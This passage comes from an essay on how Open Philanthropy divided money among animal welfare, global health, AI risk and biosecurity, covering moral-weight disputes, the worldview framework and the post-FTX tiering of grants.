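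Oehlsen was replying to Ariel Simnegar, who had argued that Open Philanthropy should increase its animal funding over several years to nearly a majority of its near-termist giving. By Simnegar's count, animals had received an average of 17% of that giving each year.

The argument relied on moral weights from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had received $315,500 from Open Philanthropy in 2021 for work on the subject. Its team, which included philosophers, psychologists and an entomologist, estimated each species' "welfare range" as a fraction of the human range. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare that a member of the species can have. Simnegar took the research to imply that hurting a chicken is about a third as bad as hurting a human in a similar way. On these figures, the average cage-free campaign does about 1,000 times as much good per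 dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next dollar given to the campaigns does only a tenth as much good as the average one, it still does about 100 times as much good as a dollar given to those charities.

Rethink Priorities had assumed that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes (hedonism) and that a unit of welfare matters equally in any species. Simnegar argued that giving up either assumption would not make the nets the better choice. The factor of 1,000 falls to 10 if pleasure and pain make up only 1% of what matters, or if a unit of human welfare matters 100 times as much as the same unit in a chicken.

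But the two discounts multiply. Someone who accepts both gets a factor of 0.1, and so should prefer the nets by ten to one. Simnegar saw that doubts could combine this way and thought the combinations implausible too, partly because of how people behave in severe pain. Patients with chronic musculoskeletal pain, for instance, would accept a one-in-five risk of death for a four-in-five chance of a cure. Their willingness is good evidence that pain is far more than 1% of what matters in a human life, but it has no bearing on whether a chicken's pain matters as much as a person's.

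Simnegar also compared animal welfare with AI. In 2017, 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave most of its long-termist money to AI risk, although many thoughtful people doubt that AI is dangerous. If it could give most of one budget to AI despite that controversy, it is hard to see why controversy should keep it from giving most of another to animals. Open Philanthropy could answer that it had put a boundary between animals and people and none between AI and pandemics, but Simnegar was questioning the boundary between animals and people.

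### What Open Philanthropy disputed

Oehlsen replied that Open Philanthropy's estimates put the gap between the next animal grant and the next human grant within one order of magnitude, while Simnegar had put it at three. She considered one order of magnitude well within the margin of error and did not say which grant was ahead.

She gave several reasons for the difference. The figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick 2016 calculation based on the first successes of several American campaigns. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had funded many of the strongest opportunities, and it thought the next animal grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar used. It also assumed a narrower welfare range and lower moral weights than Simnegar did. She read the claim of 1,000 as implying that moving one hen to better conditions for 0.85 of a year was worth as much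 as a year of human life.

Going from a factor of 1,000 to one of 10 or less means dividing by at least 100. The weaker opportunities account for a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of at least 20 for the moral weights and the welfare range together. These numbers accounted for the largest part of the disagreement, and outsiders could not check them. Oehlsen was wary of publishing them because Open Philanthropy was very unsure of them and did not want people to read too much into its views. The weights drew partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on which beings matter morally.

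If Open Philanthropy decided to equalise returns between animals and people, even a small gap would shift a lot of money. Karnofsky had guessed that ten times the money does about twice the good. If that holds at every scale, a budget has to grow about 2.7 times before the value of an extra dollar halves. Suppose the next dollar for animals does twice as much good as the next dollar for people, which is well inside Oehlsen's margin of error. If returns on the human side stay flat, animals would go from 17% of near-termist money to about 46%. If instead the next dollar for people does twice as much good, the animals' share would fall to about 6%. The estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is a poor guide to a budget that changes this much on a factor of two. This is probably the best practical argument for keeping separate bars for animals and people.

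In 2018, though, Open Philanthropy justified the boundary differently, relying heavily on the claim that the two views might have no common unit. By 2023 it had a common unit, though a shaky one, and had used it to estimate the gap. Oehlsen said the organisation was unsure "conceptually" whether it should be equalising returns across the boundary. She expected it to change the allocation, after giving programme staff plenty of notice, if it became confident that it should equalise returns and that the gap was large.

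She hoped to publish more on the subject but would not commit to a date. A year later Simnegar complained that the details behind Open Philanthropy's estimates were still unknown, and that the organization was giving six times as much to global health as to animals.

### The problem of units again

Rethink Priorities applied method A to more species, setting the human at 1 and expressing every other species as a fraction of that. Open Philanthropy resisted the resulting weights, and so did Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion of Simnegar's case. He thought the method largely assumed its conclusion by measuring every species against the human.

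Shulman compared an elephant with a fruit fly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that moral value scales with the amount of computation that pleasure and pain affect in a brain, and that on this theory an elephant counts for a million times as much as a fly. If the fly is the fixed unit, that 1% is enough to make the elephant worth at least 10,000 flies. If the elephant is the fixed unit, the theory hardly matters, because it adds only a 1% chance that the fly is worth roughly nothing. He nevertheless favoured animal work over Open Philanthropy's other near-termist grants at the margin, because so few other funders supported it.

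Bob Fischer, who led the Rethink Priorities project, pointed out that there are also theories on which a larger brain means less intense pain, since a clever animal has other ways of staying out of danger. He thought everyone should want a method in which an unlikely theory does not dominate the result just because it posits the largest difference between species. That is reasonable, but it does not determine which unit to hold fixed. In a later remark quoted in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*, Fischer said that Rethink Priorities now endorsed only the figures in its book.

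Simnegar's argument about hedonism has the same weakness. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes a donor who funds global health mainly because the people he might save want to live. If he came to believe that only pleasure and pain matter, he would care much less about saving them. Hedonism therefore lowers the value of the nets, so a donor who doubts hedonism cannot treat that value as fixed.

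Suppose a dollar for the campaigns does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for the nets if hedonism is true, and a tenth as much if it is false, and the donor thinks each equally likely. If the unit is the good done by a dollar for the nets, a dollar for the campaigns is worth about 500 on average. If the unit is the good done by a dollar for the campaigns, a dollar for the nets is worth either a thousandth or 10, which averages to about 5. The choice of unit therefore determines which option looks better, and someone can prefer the nets without being at all confident that hedonism is false.

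### Why there is only one animal bucket

Open Philanthropy knew that people who agree about cows may disagree about chickens or fish, but it used a single bucket for animals. Its animal-inclusive view covers most "relevant" species of fish, birds and mammals, by which Open Philanthropy meant animals it saw significant opportunities to help cost-effectively. Which animals counted therefore depended partly on whether a funder could help them cost-effectively. The list did not mention shrimp or insects.

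The cost-effectiveness comparison that favours hens over people can also favour smaller animals over hens. Vasco Grilo, whose analysis Simnegar had used, estimated that chicken campaigns are 1,510 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and that a programme for more humane slaughter of farmed shrimp is 43,500 times as cost-effective as those charities. Taken at face value, these estimates make the shrimp programme almost 29 times as cost-effective as the chicken campaigns. A donor who cares about chickens but not shrimp is then in the same position as a human-centric donor before the boundary protected her, and all four of Open Philanthropy's objections to a single metric also apply to the chicken donor's case.

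*Saving human lives cheaply* includes effects on soil nematodes, which are worms much smaller than shrimp. It assumes that their lives are bad on balance but allows that they could easily be good, in which case nearly every intervention it covers could be harmful. A funder might understandably want to stop before counting animals this small, but moral weights alone don't determine where to stop unless the funder gives some animals a weight of zero.

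In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also planned, by default, not to enter new causes in the near term. It said that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It added that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

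The announcement did not name the sub-causes, and Open Philanthropy did not publish a list, so most of what is known comes from people in the affected fields. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* reported that Good Ventures would no longer allow Open Philanthropy to fund work on wild animals. According to a comment under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The commenter thought it had probably lost money for work on digital sentience too, but called this speculative. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to keep Rethink Priorities' insect work going through 2026.

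If these reports are right, the animal bucket in practice came to cover only farmed vertebrates. Moral weight might explain part of this. In the discussion under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that he had thought for a long time about funding work on insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and had not yet been convinced. But moral weight cannot explain a line between farmed and wild animals, since a wild duck matters no less than a farmed one. Someone might think wild animals are harder to help, but that would be a reason to rank those grants low within the bucket rather than rule them out in advance.

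Moskovitz considered limits and risks that a last-dollar calculation leaves out. He wrote that nearly every cause took some of his finite energy, and that he found it harder to give that energy where he lacked conviction. In the same discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, he suggested that research on digital minds could hurt the wider movement's image by encouraging people to think that worries about AI are all about machines becoming conscious. He later retracted part of that comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the decision, replied that a community has badly lost its way if it ignores whether the minds it aims to control have moral value.

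Demands on a donor's time and risks to their reputation are real drawbacks, and a funder that ignored them might soon lose its donor. But they aren't evidence about which beings matter or which views lack a common unit. Open Philanthropy's framework had always left the donors to decide how much each bucket received, and in 2024 they also decided which animals the money could help.

The farm animal budget stayed separate from the money for other causes. When a commenter worried that Good Ventures was taking money from animals to spend on AI, they were told that the farm animal budget would not change and that money from the abandoned strategies would go to other work on farm animals. If all grants had competed on one metric, nothing would have kept that money from going to other causes.

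Good Ventures updated its position in October 2025 and became open to funding work on digital minds if Open Philanthropy recommended it. The update did not mention invertebrates or wild animals. Open Philanthropy was still working out where the research should "slot in", and the 2018 worldviews are little help in deciding. Digital minds are neither people nor animals, and if they ever exist in large numbers, it will probably be in the long-term future. Long-termists disagree about whether such minds matter, much as near-termists disagree about hens, but unlike the near-termists, they share a budget.

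## Why AI risk and biosecurity were put under one heading

AI risk and biosecurity shared a category two years before Karnofsky wrote about worldviews. In June 2014, Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell and had not yet chosen its causes. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) set out which of the worst dangers looked most worth funding. He defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, whether by sharply slowing the rise in living standards or by killing everyone.

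### A category older than the worldviews

Berger judged these risks by their importance, tractability and "crowdedness" (how much attention others already pay to them). They did well on importance almost by definition. They also did well on crowdedness, because insurers and governments tend to neglect very unlikely events and many of the people who would benefit are not yet born. They did badly on tractability, because a funder would struggle to know whether it had reduced a risk at all.

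He began with a long list of dangers that included asteroids, volcanic eruptions and geomagnetic storms. He became less worried about the natural ones because our species has survived for several hundred thousand years. If it had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the natural risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years. He admitted that this reasoning is a little suspect, because nobody would be here to make the argument if the species had died out. Nuclear weapons and climate change were dangerous enough, but philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on the first and hundreds of millions on the second.

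That left three leading candidates. He ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the planet) second and AI third. He thought there might be a 1% or greater chance of extreme harm in each area within 50 to 100 years, though he found the probabilities very hard to quantify. Almost no philanthropists funded any of these areas.

AI risk and biosecurity were grouped together because they did well on the same tests, and Berger reached that result without a theory of worldviews. But his definition was already close to such a theory, because it picked out disasters by their effect on the very long run. He also noted that the importance of an unlikely catastrophe depends on how much moral weight one gives to future generations. Open Philanthropy later used much the same question to separate long-termists from near-termists.

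Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about AI in the same post. Most AI researchers did not seem to consider the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. He still thought the area might be promising, partly because he had not seen credible researchers publish a rigorous case for being unconcerned, but he expected to fund it less than the other two. Karnofsky added a note saying he was considerably more hopeful. He accepted that expert opinion gave some reason to think there was little useful preparation to do, but thought the stakes justified the work even if it had only a low chance of having any effect.

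The two men disagreed about whether high stakes can make up for expert doubt, and neither appealed to a difference in values. Karnofsky later called this kind of disagreement methodological, but the category contained something like a clash of worldviews before he had a word for it.

Over the next year AI rose to join biosecurity at the top of the list. In March 2015 GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* still ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. But a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, had already changed the staff's view of AI. An open letter after the conference persuaded them that a wide range of experts thought the risks deserved research, and Elon Musk then committed $10 million to that research. By September, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project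 Update* (2015) named just two top priorities in this category: further work on AI and the search for a full-time biosecurity specialist.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, a candidate had already accepted the biosecurity job, and staff had put significant time into a $1.2 million AI grant that convinced them the field might need a full-time hire too. Open Philanthropy's page *Global catastrophic risks*, dated 2 March 2016, listed biosecurity and AI as the only focus areas in that category.

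The pairing may partly reflect whom Open Philanthropy could hire. In an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that many of the foundation's causes had been shaped by whether it could find the right person to work on them. If a brilliant geoengineering specialist had applied in 2015, the category might well have included geoengineering too.

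### From long-termism to catastrophic risk

The 2018 framework provided a theoretical rationale for this existing category. Open Philanthropy thought reducing catastrophic risks was among the most promising work by long-termist standards, and it expected to recommend at least half of its money for long-termist giving. It already funded two causes in the category, AI and biosecurity, and planned to expand both.

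Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI also helped to justify the size of the long-termist share. It imagined deals between worldviews in which a worldview would get more money if its opportunities proved unexpectedly good. If Open Philanthropy was right about how much AI might transform society, the present was an unusually good time to influence the distant future, so long-termists should get more. A debatable belief about AI therefore enlarged a budget that also paid for work on pandemics.

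In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its causes between two chief executives along the boundary between worldviews. Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that Berger would share the job with him. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the effort to recruit more people to protect the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animals and criminal justice reform, among other causes.

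Values play a surprisingly small part in Karnofsky's account of this division. He began with evidence, saying that Berger's team gave more weight to precedent and track record, while his own tended to work on problems where both were thin. He then said that Berger's team could generally expect recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some of the premises behind the long-termist work might stay unclear for decades. He came to the teams' different metrics only after these two points. His team judged a grant by whether it made a very long-lasting, positive future more likely, and Berger's judged it by its effect on health and wellbeing.

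He also dropped the word "near-termist" for Berger's portfolio, partly because it wrongly implied that this work does not value future generations. If both teams value future generations, much of the difference between them is in how far they will act without evidence. That difference was a matter of degree, since Berger's team also funded policy advocacy and scientific research that would probably fail but might achieve a great deal.

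Open Philanthropy kept using the word "longtermism" for two more years. On 10 May 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still described grants in "our Longtermism portfolio", but by 29 September Open Philanthropy (2023) was recruiting for its "Global Catastrophic Risks" teams. Karnofsky had stepped down as co-chief executive in July to work only on AI (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*), but AI and biosecurity stayed under one manager. Howie Lempel ran all the catastrophic-risk work on an interim basis from early 2024, and that November Berger (2024) advertised for a permanent successor in *Open Phil is hiring a leader for all our Global Catastrophic Risks*.

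In a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) explained that Open Philanthropy chose the new label because it thought AI and biological risks could threaten many people's lives in the near future and were not only "long-term" issues.

In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) noticed that several organisations in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, were moving away from the word "longtermism" at about the same time. He guessed that they were doing so almost entirely out of concern for public relations. Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had argued for talking more about the risks themselves, replied that this was mostly not her reason. She had drafted her argument in the summer of 2022, and favoured the new term more strongly as she came to expect advanced AI sooner. She also thought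 that people doing outreach often cared mainly about the risks and used "longtermism" out of habit.

The two labels suggest different reasons for doing the same work. As Barnes pointed out, a long-termist sees an enormous difference between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills 99% of people but lets humanity recover. Someone who cares only about people alive today sees a difference of about 1%.

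The definition of the category has moved in the same direction. Berger's 2014 definition required a change in humanity's long-term course. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* now defines a global catastrophic risk by the severe or irreversible harm it could do to people around the world, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. A pandemic that killed 50 million people and ended within two years would surely count under this definition, but might not have under Berger's.

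### What the two causes share

The main argument for keeping AI risk and biosecurity together is that a person can want to fund both for the same reason. If she cares about civilisation's long-run prospects, it doesn't matter to her whether a virus or an AI destroys them. She may be unsure which danger is greater, but this looks like uncertainty about facts, which a funder using Open Philanthropy's framework handles with probabilities inside a bucket.

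A credence affects funding differently within a bucket than between buckets. Suppose a dollar for AI safety does 20 units of good if dangerous AI is coming soon and none if it is not, while a dollar for biosecurity does 1 unit either way. A long-termist who thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI is coming soon values the AI dollar at 2 units. She funds AI safety first and turns to biosecurity only when the return on AI safety has fallen by half. If the claim about AI were instead a worldview with its own bucket, and she sized buckets by credence, AI safety would get 10% of the money however good its grants were.

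AI and biosecurity therefore have no credences of their own under the 2018 scheme. A funder needs a credence in long-termism to decide how big the bucket is, and probabilities for various disasters to decide how to spend it. Open Philanthropy treated doubts about whether chickens are conscious the same way, so the grouping is at least consistent with its other choices.

The two fields also depended on some of the same outside money. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a large funder of both AI safety and pandemic prevention until FTX collapsed in late 2022. Berger wrote that the loss more than halved the money Open Philanthropy expected itself and other philanthropists to put toward reducing catastrophic risks in the future. Because Open Philanthropy used one metric, it could respond in one step by raising a single cost-effectiveness bar for the whole portfolio.

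Lack of feedback is a weaker reason for grouping AI risk and biosecurity. Nobody can observe an extinction that a grant prevented, whether AI or a pathogen would have caused it. But biosecurity work can produce visible results, because some measures that would help against an engineered pathogen also help against ordinary influenza. GiveWell noticed this in 2015 and thought that visible short-run benefits might make the work easier to sustain, but might also distract people from the long-run danger. By the standards Karnofsky used in 2021, some pandemic work would fit comfortably in Berger's portfolio.

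The argument from shared staff is strong in only some parts of the organisation. In 2015 GiveWell thought biosecurity was complex enough to need specialists, while a generalist could cover most other catastrophic risks, including AI. By late 2023 Open Philanthropy had separate teams for biosecurity, AI governance and technical AI safety. Grantmakers in the two fields evidently do not need to share an office or a budget.

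But the teams shared a unit that compared causes and another that paid for "capacity building", which means finding and training people to work on catastrophic risks. Capacity-building spending would be hard to divide between the two fields. If a university group introduces students to both dangers, and some go on to study viruses while others study machine learning, there is no obvious formula for splitting the group's grant. GiveWell had also been looking for grants that "cut across risks", such as those for better forecasting of future dangers or better ways to govern new technologies.

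When Coefficient Giving turned its focus areas into separate funds in November 2025, it divided this work between the AI fund and a fund for cross-cutting work, but kept the same team doing the same things. So an organisation can separate its funds without separating its staff, although someone still has to decide which fund pays for a grant that serves both.

### Should each threat have its own bucket?

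A critic could argue that, on the face of it, the claim that AI will soon transform the world deserves its own bucket as much as the claim that hens matter. Karnofsky's definition of a worldview allows for beliefs about facts, and this one is highly debatable and favours a certain kind of giving. Many people who are keen to prevent the next pandemic do not believe it.

Open Philanthropy could reply that this is a factual belief, which people can change in response to evidence. Berger, for example, ranked AI behind biosecurity and geoengineering in 2014, but wrote ten years later that continued rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI and to put more importance on avoiding bad ones. Some of his colleagues had expected such advances and were less surprised. An experiment on hens is unlikely to change anyone's view of their moral weight in the same way.

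This is a good reply to someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely, but a poor one to someone who distrusts the reasoning behind the estimate. Pandemics have killed millions many times, so a cautious donor can estimate the chance of another from history. No AI system has come close to ending civilisation, so the case for worrying about it relies much more on argument. A donor might accept the first kind of estimate and reject the second, just as Berger was inclined to defer to expert opinion about AI in 2014 while ranking biosecurity first. If Open Philanthropy turns this donor's distrust into a 5% probability and multiplies it by the value of the whole future, it treats her the way it said the default approach unfairly treats people who are sceptical of speculation.

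Open Philanthropy might say that she is already a near-termist, since distrust of speculation is part of what defines that worldview. But from 2021 the biosecurity budget was in the long-termist portfolio, where the metric was the probability of a very good and long-lasting future. Biosecurity, her preferred way of preventing catastrophes, was therefore funded under a worldview whose methods she rejects, and it competed with the AI grants she finds least convincing.

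The 2018 framework allowed one worldview to have several buckets of money, including narrower ones. Open Philanthropy described a "cluster" of long-termist buckets, and one criterion it listed for a possible bucket was "reduce pandemic risk as much as possible", subject to some conditions on the grants.

This gives less support to dividing by threat than it may seem to. The pandemic bucket was an example of a format that staff might try, alongside one for the best breakthroughs in basic science, and they hoped experimenting would reveal their main disagreements. The bucket was not tied to a worldview, and the example gives no size for it. If the funder sizes it by comparing pandemics with AI on the long-termist metric, the result should be much the same as under a single budget, apart from some delay in moving the money. If the funder uses another method, it needs to explain that method.

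Diminishing returns are another reason to treat the fields separately, since heavy spending in one does not use up the opportunities in the other. A single metric can account for this only if the funder can estimate how fast returns fall in each field. Berger wrote that where Open Philanthropy lacked clear data, it assumed by default that returns are logarithmic, so that 1% less money in a field makes the next grant about 1% more cost-effective. That assumption is reasonable, but applying it to both fields shows little about how AI safety and biosecurity differ. A funder who relies on it may do about as well with separate budgets that it revises every few years.

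The remaining argument is that preventing catastrophes might be worth funding solely for the sake of people alive now, as Open Philanthropy conceded. A near-termist could therefore want to fund both AI safety and biosecurity, but perhaps in quite different proportions from a long-termist.

Consider two grants in a world of 8 billion people:

- The pandemic grant lowers by one in a million the chance of a pandemic that would kill a tenth of the population, after which civilisation would recover.
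- The AI grant lowers by one in ten million the chance of an AI disaster that would kill everyone.

Each grant saves 800 lives in expectation, so someone who counts only present lives should be indifferent between them. A long-termist should much prefer the AI grant, because it also protects every future generation. The long-termist metric can therefore compare the two causes, but it favours whichever is more likely to end in extinction. A commenter in the discussion that Barnes started thought non-extinction catastrophes might be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. He gave the example of a virus that kills half of humanity but never reaches people in bunkers and remote villages. Another replied that a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable to other dangers for a long time, so humanity might still lose its future. If the first commenter is right, a near-termist has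 even more reason to give biosecurity a larger share than a long-termist would.

It isn't obvious that she should. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that if AI goes well, the lives of people who already exist could become more than a thousand times better. On that view AI might dominate even for someone who gives no thought to future generations. (He added that she might then prefer to speed AI up, which is hardly a comfortable result for a programme on AI risk.)

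The concession about present people poses more of a problem for the boundary between catastrophic risks and other causes than for any division within the category. Barnes asked why anyone would give to global health if preventing catastrophes is the most cost-effective way to help people alive today. The two would be competing on one metric, so worldview diversification would not justify giving to global health. Ian David Moss, whose Effective Institutions Project makes rough estimates of this kind, replied that preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even over ten years, if one accepted very uncertain estimates. He thought global health had won only among causes with a highly developed evidence base. He had not yet compared either with work on animals.

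His answer fits Karnofsky's 2021 account. If evidence separates malaria nets from AI safety, both can aim to help people alive today and still belong in different budgets. But biosecurity, which can draw on a long record of pandemics, would then lie somewhere between the two, so the reason for putting all of it with AI must be convenience or the long-termist metric.

### How far the threats overlap

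Concern about AI and biology interacting came after the two risks were grouped, so it cannot explain the original grouping. In 2014, Berger's list of AI dangers covered accidents, crime, unemployment and powerful autonomous systems, and his biological dangers came from nature and from biotechnology. He did not suggest that AI and biology interacted.

In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving described two ways AI might make biological disasters more likely. AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons, and highly capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. The call also covered dangers that don't require AI, such as well-meaning scientists creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life.

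The evidence on whether AI helps people make weapons has been mixed. Berger mentioned two early studies of language models by groups that Open Philanthropy funded. One found that the models could help people with little training develop new pathogens. The other, from the research organisation RAND, reported that the models then available did not increase the risk of a biological attack. He noted that the two studies looked at somewhat different conditions.

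A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested 153 novices on laboratory work. Of those with help from AI models, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people and five. These numbers are too small to rule out either a fair amount of help or none. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about what a better model could do for a trained biologist.

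Suppose the link between AI risk and biosecurity is nevertheless strong, with a 4% chance of an AI-assisted attack that would do 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 4 units. The AI team can pay for safeguards that halve the chance of an attack, and the biosecurity team can pay for defences that halve the harm. Either programme alone saves 2 units. Together they cut the expected loss to 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit, which saves 3. If each team evaluates its programme without accounting for the other, their estimated savings will add up to 4 units.

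They can correct this by sharing their plans and estimates. If the safeguards are already in place, the biosecurity team should count only 1 unit for its defences against AI-assisted attacks, then add whatever good they would do against influenza or mirror bacteria. The team can make this calculation even if it has its own budget. Open Philanthropy was already trying to coordinate in late 2023, when it listed a possible specialism in biosecurity and AI within its AI governance team, responsible for grants on the subject.

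With a shared budget, a funder could move money between AI risk and biosecurity if a calculation showed that the next dollar would do more good in one than in the other. That benefit comes from having a common metric, and it would be just as large if the two threats were unrelated. Causal overlap alone has not led Open Philanthropy to merge budgets elsewhere. Bird flu can spread quickly through crowded poultry farms, so people who want to prevent pandemics have an interest in how farmers keep hens, yet farm animal welfare stayed in the other portfolio.

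## How money is divided between AI and biosecurity in practice

When two causes share a bucket, the funder sets a total for the bucket, estimates how much good its last dollar will do, and funds the grants that would do more good per dollar than that. AI's share is the sum of the AI grants she funds, so she doesn't have to decide in advance how much each cause should get.

Say she has $100 million and three applicants:

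- An AI safety institute could use $60 million. The first $30 million would do 9 units of good per million dollars, and the next $30 million would do 4.
- A vaccine project could also use $60 million. The first $40 million would do 6 units per million, and the remaining $20 million would do 3.
- A training programme that serves both fields wants $20 million and would do 5 units per million.

She funds the best use of the money first and works down. She gives $30 million to the institute, then $40 million to the vaccine and $20 million to training. Her last $10 million goes back to the institute, where it yields 4 units per million. In total, AI and biosecurity get $40 million each.

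Suppose she decides that AI work does only half as much good as she thought. The institute still gets its first $30 million, at 4.5 units, but its last $10 million goes to the vaccine project instead, and AI's share of the two-cause total falls from 50% to 37.5%. If she instead doubles her original estimate, the institute gets the full $60 million, the vaccine project gets $40 million and the training programme gets nothing, even though her estimate of the training programme's value hasn't changed.

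Dividing money between AI and biosecurity requires numbers that Open Philanthropy had trouble getting. It tried to estimate directly what the last dollar spent would achieve, and later settled for a rougher method.

### What the last long-termist dollar buys

Ajeya Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy who worked on how much money each worldview should get. She described that work in a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, titled *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She estimated a cost of roughly $200 trillion per world saved, in expectation. This is equivalent to spending $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage points off the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

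The figure was an estimate for biosecurity research that would speed up the response to new pathogens. Cotra called it conservative and a lower bound on what long-termist money could achieve, and said that Open Philanthropy thought AI work was currently more cost-effective. Staff were already confident that the organisation could sensibly spend all its money in the near-termist bucket, and the project was meant to find out whether the same was true of the long-termist one.

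A lower bound answers that question well enough, but it is a poor threshold for judging grants. If the last dollars spent could actually buy the same 0.01 points for $5 billion, a $15 billion proposal to do so would pass a $20 billion threshold despite costing three times as much as it should. A week after the interview came out, Cotra (2021) wrote in *AMA* that she was still trying to work out how much risk reduction the last long-termist dollar would buy.

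The estimate also suggests that a funder can rank AI first without giving it the most money. If AI work is better but runs out of good grants early, a funder with a large enough budget will spend more on biosecurity than on AI. The last dollar would then go to biosecurity, and its value there would be the minimum that grants in either cause had to meet.

The research looks much less attractive by near-termist standards. Dividing $200 trillion by 8 billion people gives $25,000 per life, or about $625 per year of life if each person has 40 years left. Karnofsky's 2016 figure for malaria nets was $100 per year of life, so a human-centric donor who ignored future generations would choose the nets.

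AI's place in the ranking depended partly on a forecast. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, at 10% or more within 20 years. Cotra spent about two years on a report that tested this, because the answer affected how much AI should get relative to other long-termist goals and, indirectly, how much long-termism should get overall. In early 2021 she put the chance by 2036 at 12% to 15%, with a median date between 2050 and 2060. Her own earlier guess for 2036 had been perhaps 20% or 25%. If the value of AI grants were simply proportional to that probability, her revision would have cut it by about two-fifths, not far from the halving in the example above. (She added that the work had made transformative AI feel more real to her and left her a little more alarmed.)

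Cotra also said the near-termist teams used quantitative estimates far more than the long-termist ones. Long-termist staff had picked problems that perhaps ten people in the world were working on, so they spent much of their effort persuading potential grantees that the work was reasonable at all.

### The ranking after FTX

In November 2022, after FTX had collapsed and Meta's share price had fallen, Open Philanthropy paused most new long-termist funding commitments. The pause lasted until about the end of the year and covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. The exceptions were mainly urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar for funding. In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Karnofsky explained how he had set the new bar.

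The leader of each team ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list, which also included some grants by funders linked to FTX. If staff could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose was supposed to rank higher. Staff sometimes divided a large grant into parts, because the first million dollars might do much more good than the next.

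Karnofsky and his colleagues then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and looked at what it would cost to fund everything down to a given tier. They agreed, with what he called a heavy dose of intuition, to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants in some cases, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the long-termist money Open Philanthropy gave over those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar. He still expected long-termist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost other funding.

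Karnofsky did not divide these percentages by cause, so they do not show whether AI or biosecurity lost more. The method also left most of the comparison between the two to judgement. A team leader can rank AI grants against each other, but someone still has to decide whether, for example, the tenth-best AI grant is better than the third-best biosecurity grant. Karnofsky wrote that when he merged the team leaders' lists, he mostly deferred to them and adjusted for his own views.

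Under this bar, staff were to fund anything at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4. Karnofsky assumed they would know a few of those grants well enough to compare. If a biosecurity specialist mostly remembers biosecurity grants and an AI specialist mostly remembers AI grants, their standards could diverge without anyone noticing. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, written after the organization replaced the label "longtermism", still refers readers to a post about the tiers.

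Karnofsky knew that this was not how last-dollar reasoning is supposed to work. He and others had tried to estimate the value per dollar of present and future grants, but he never trusted the results enough to let them override his informal judgement.

He therefore started by calculating how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its long-termist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% real return, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. On $10 billion, that is $800 million or $550 million a year. The bar he chose left room for spending to roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate.

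Readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. One wrote that staff at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, found it harder to judge what a new biosecurity project had to achieve than what a global health project did, and so were more hesitant to start biosecurity projects. Other readers worried that the public would treat a grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation. Both concerns seem reasonable, but the first matters more here because a cause that attracts fewer founders will later have fewer grants that can meet the funding bar.

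### How much each cause has received

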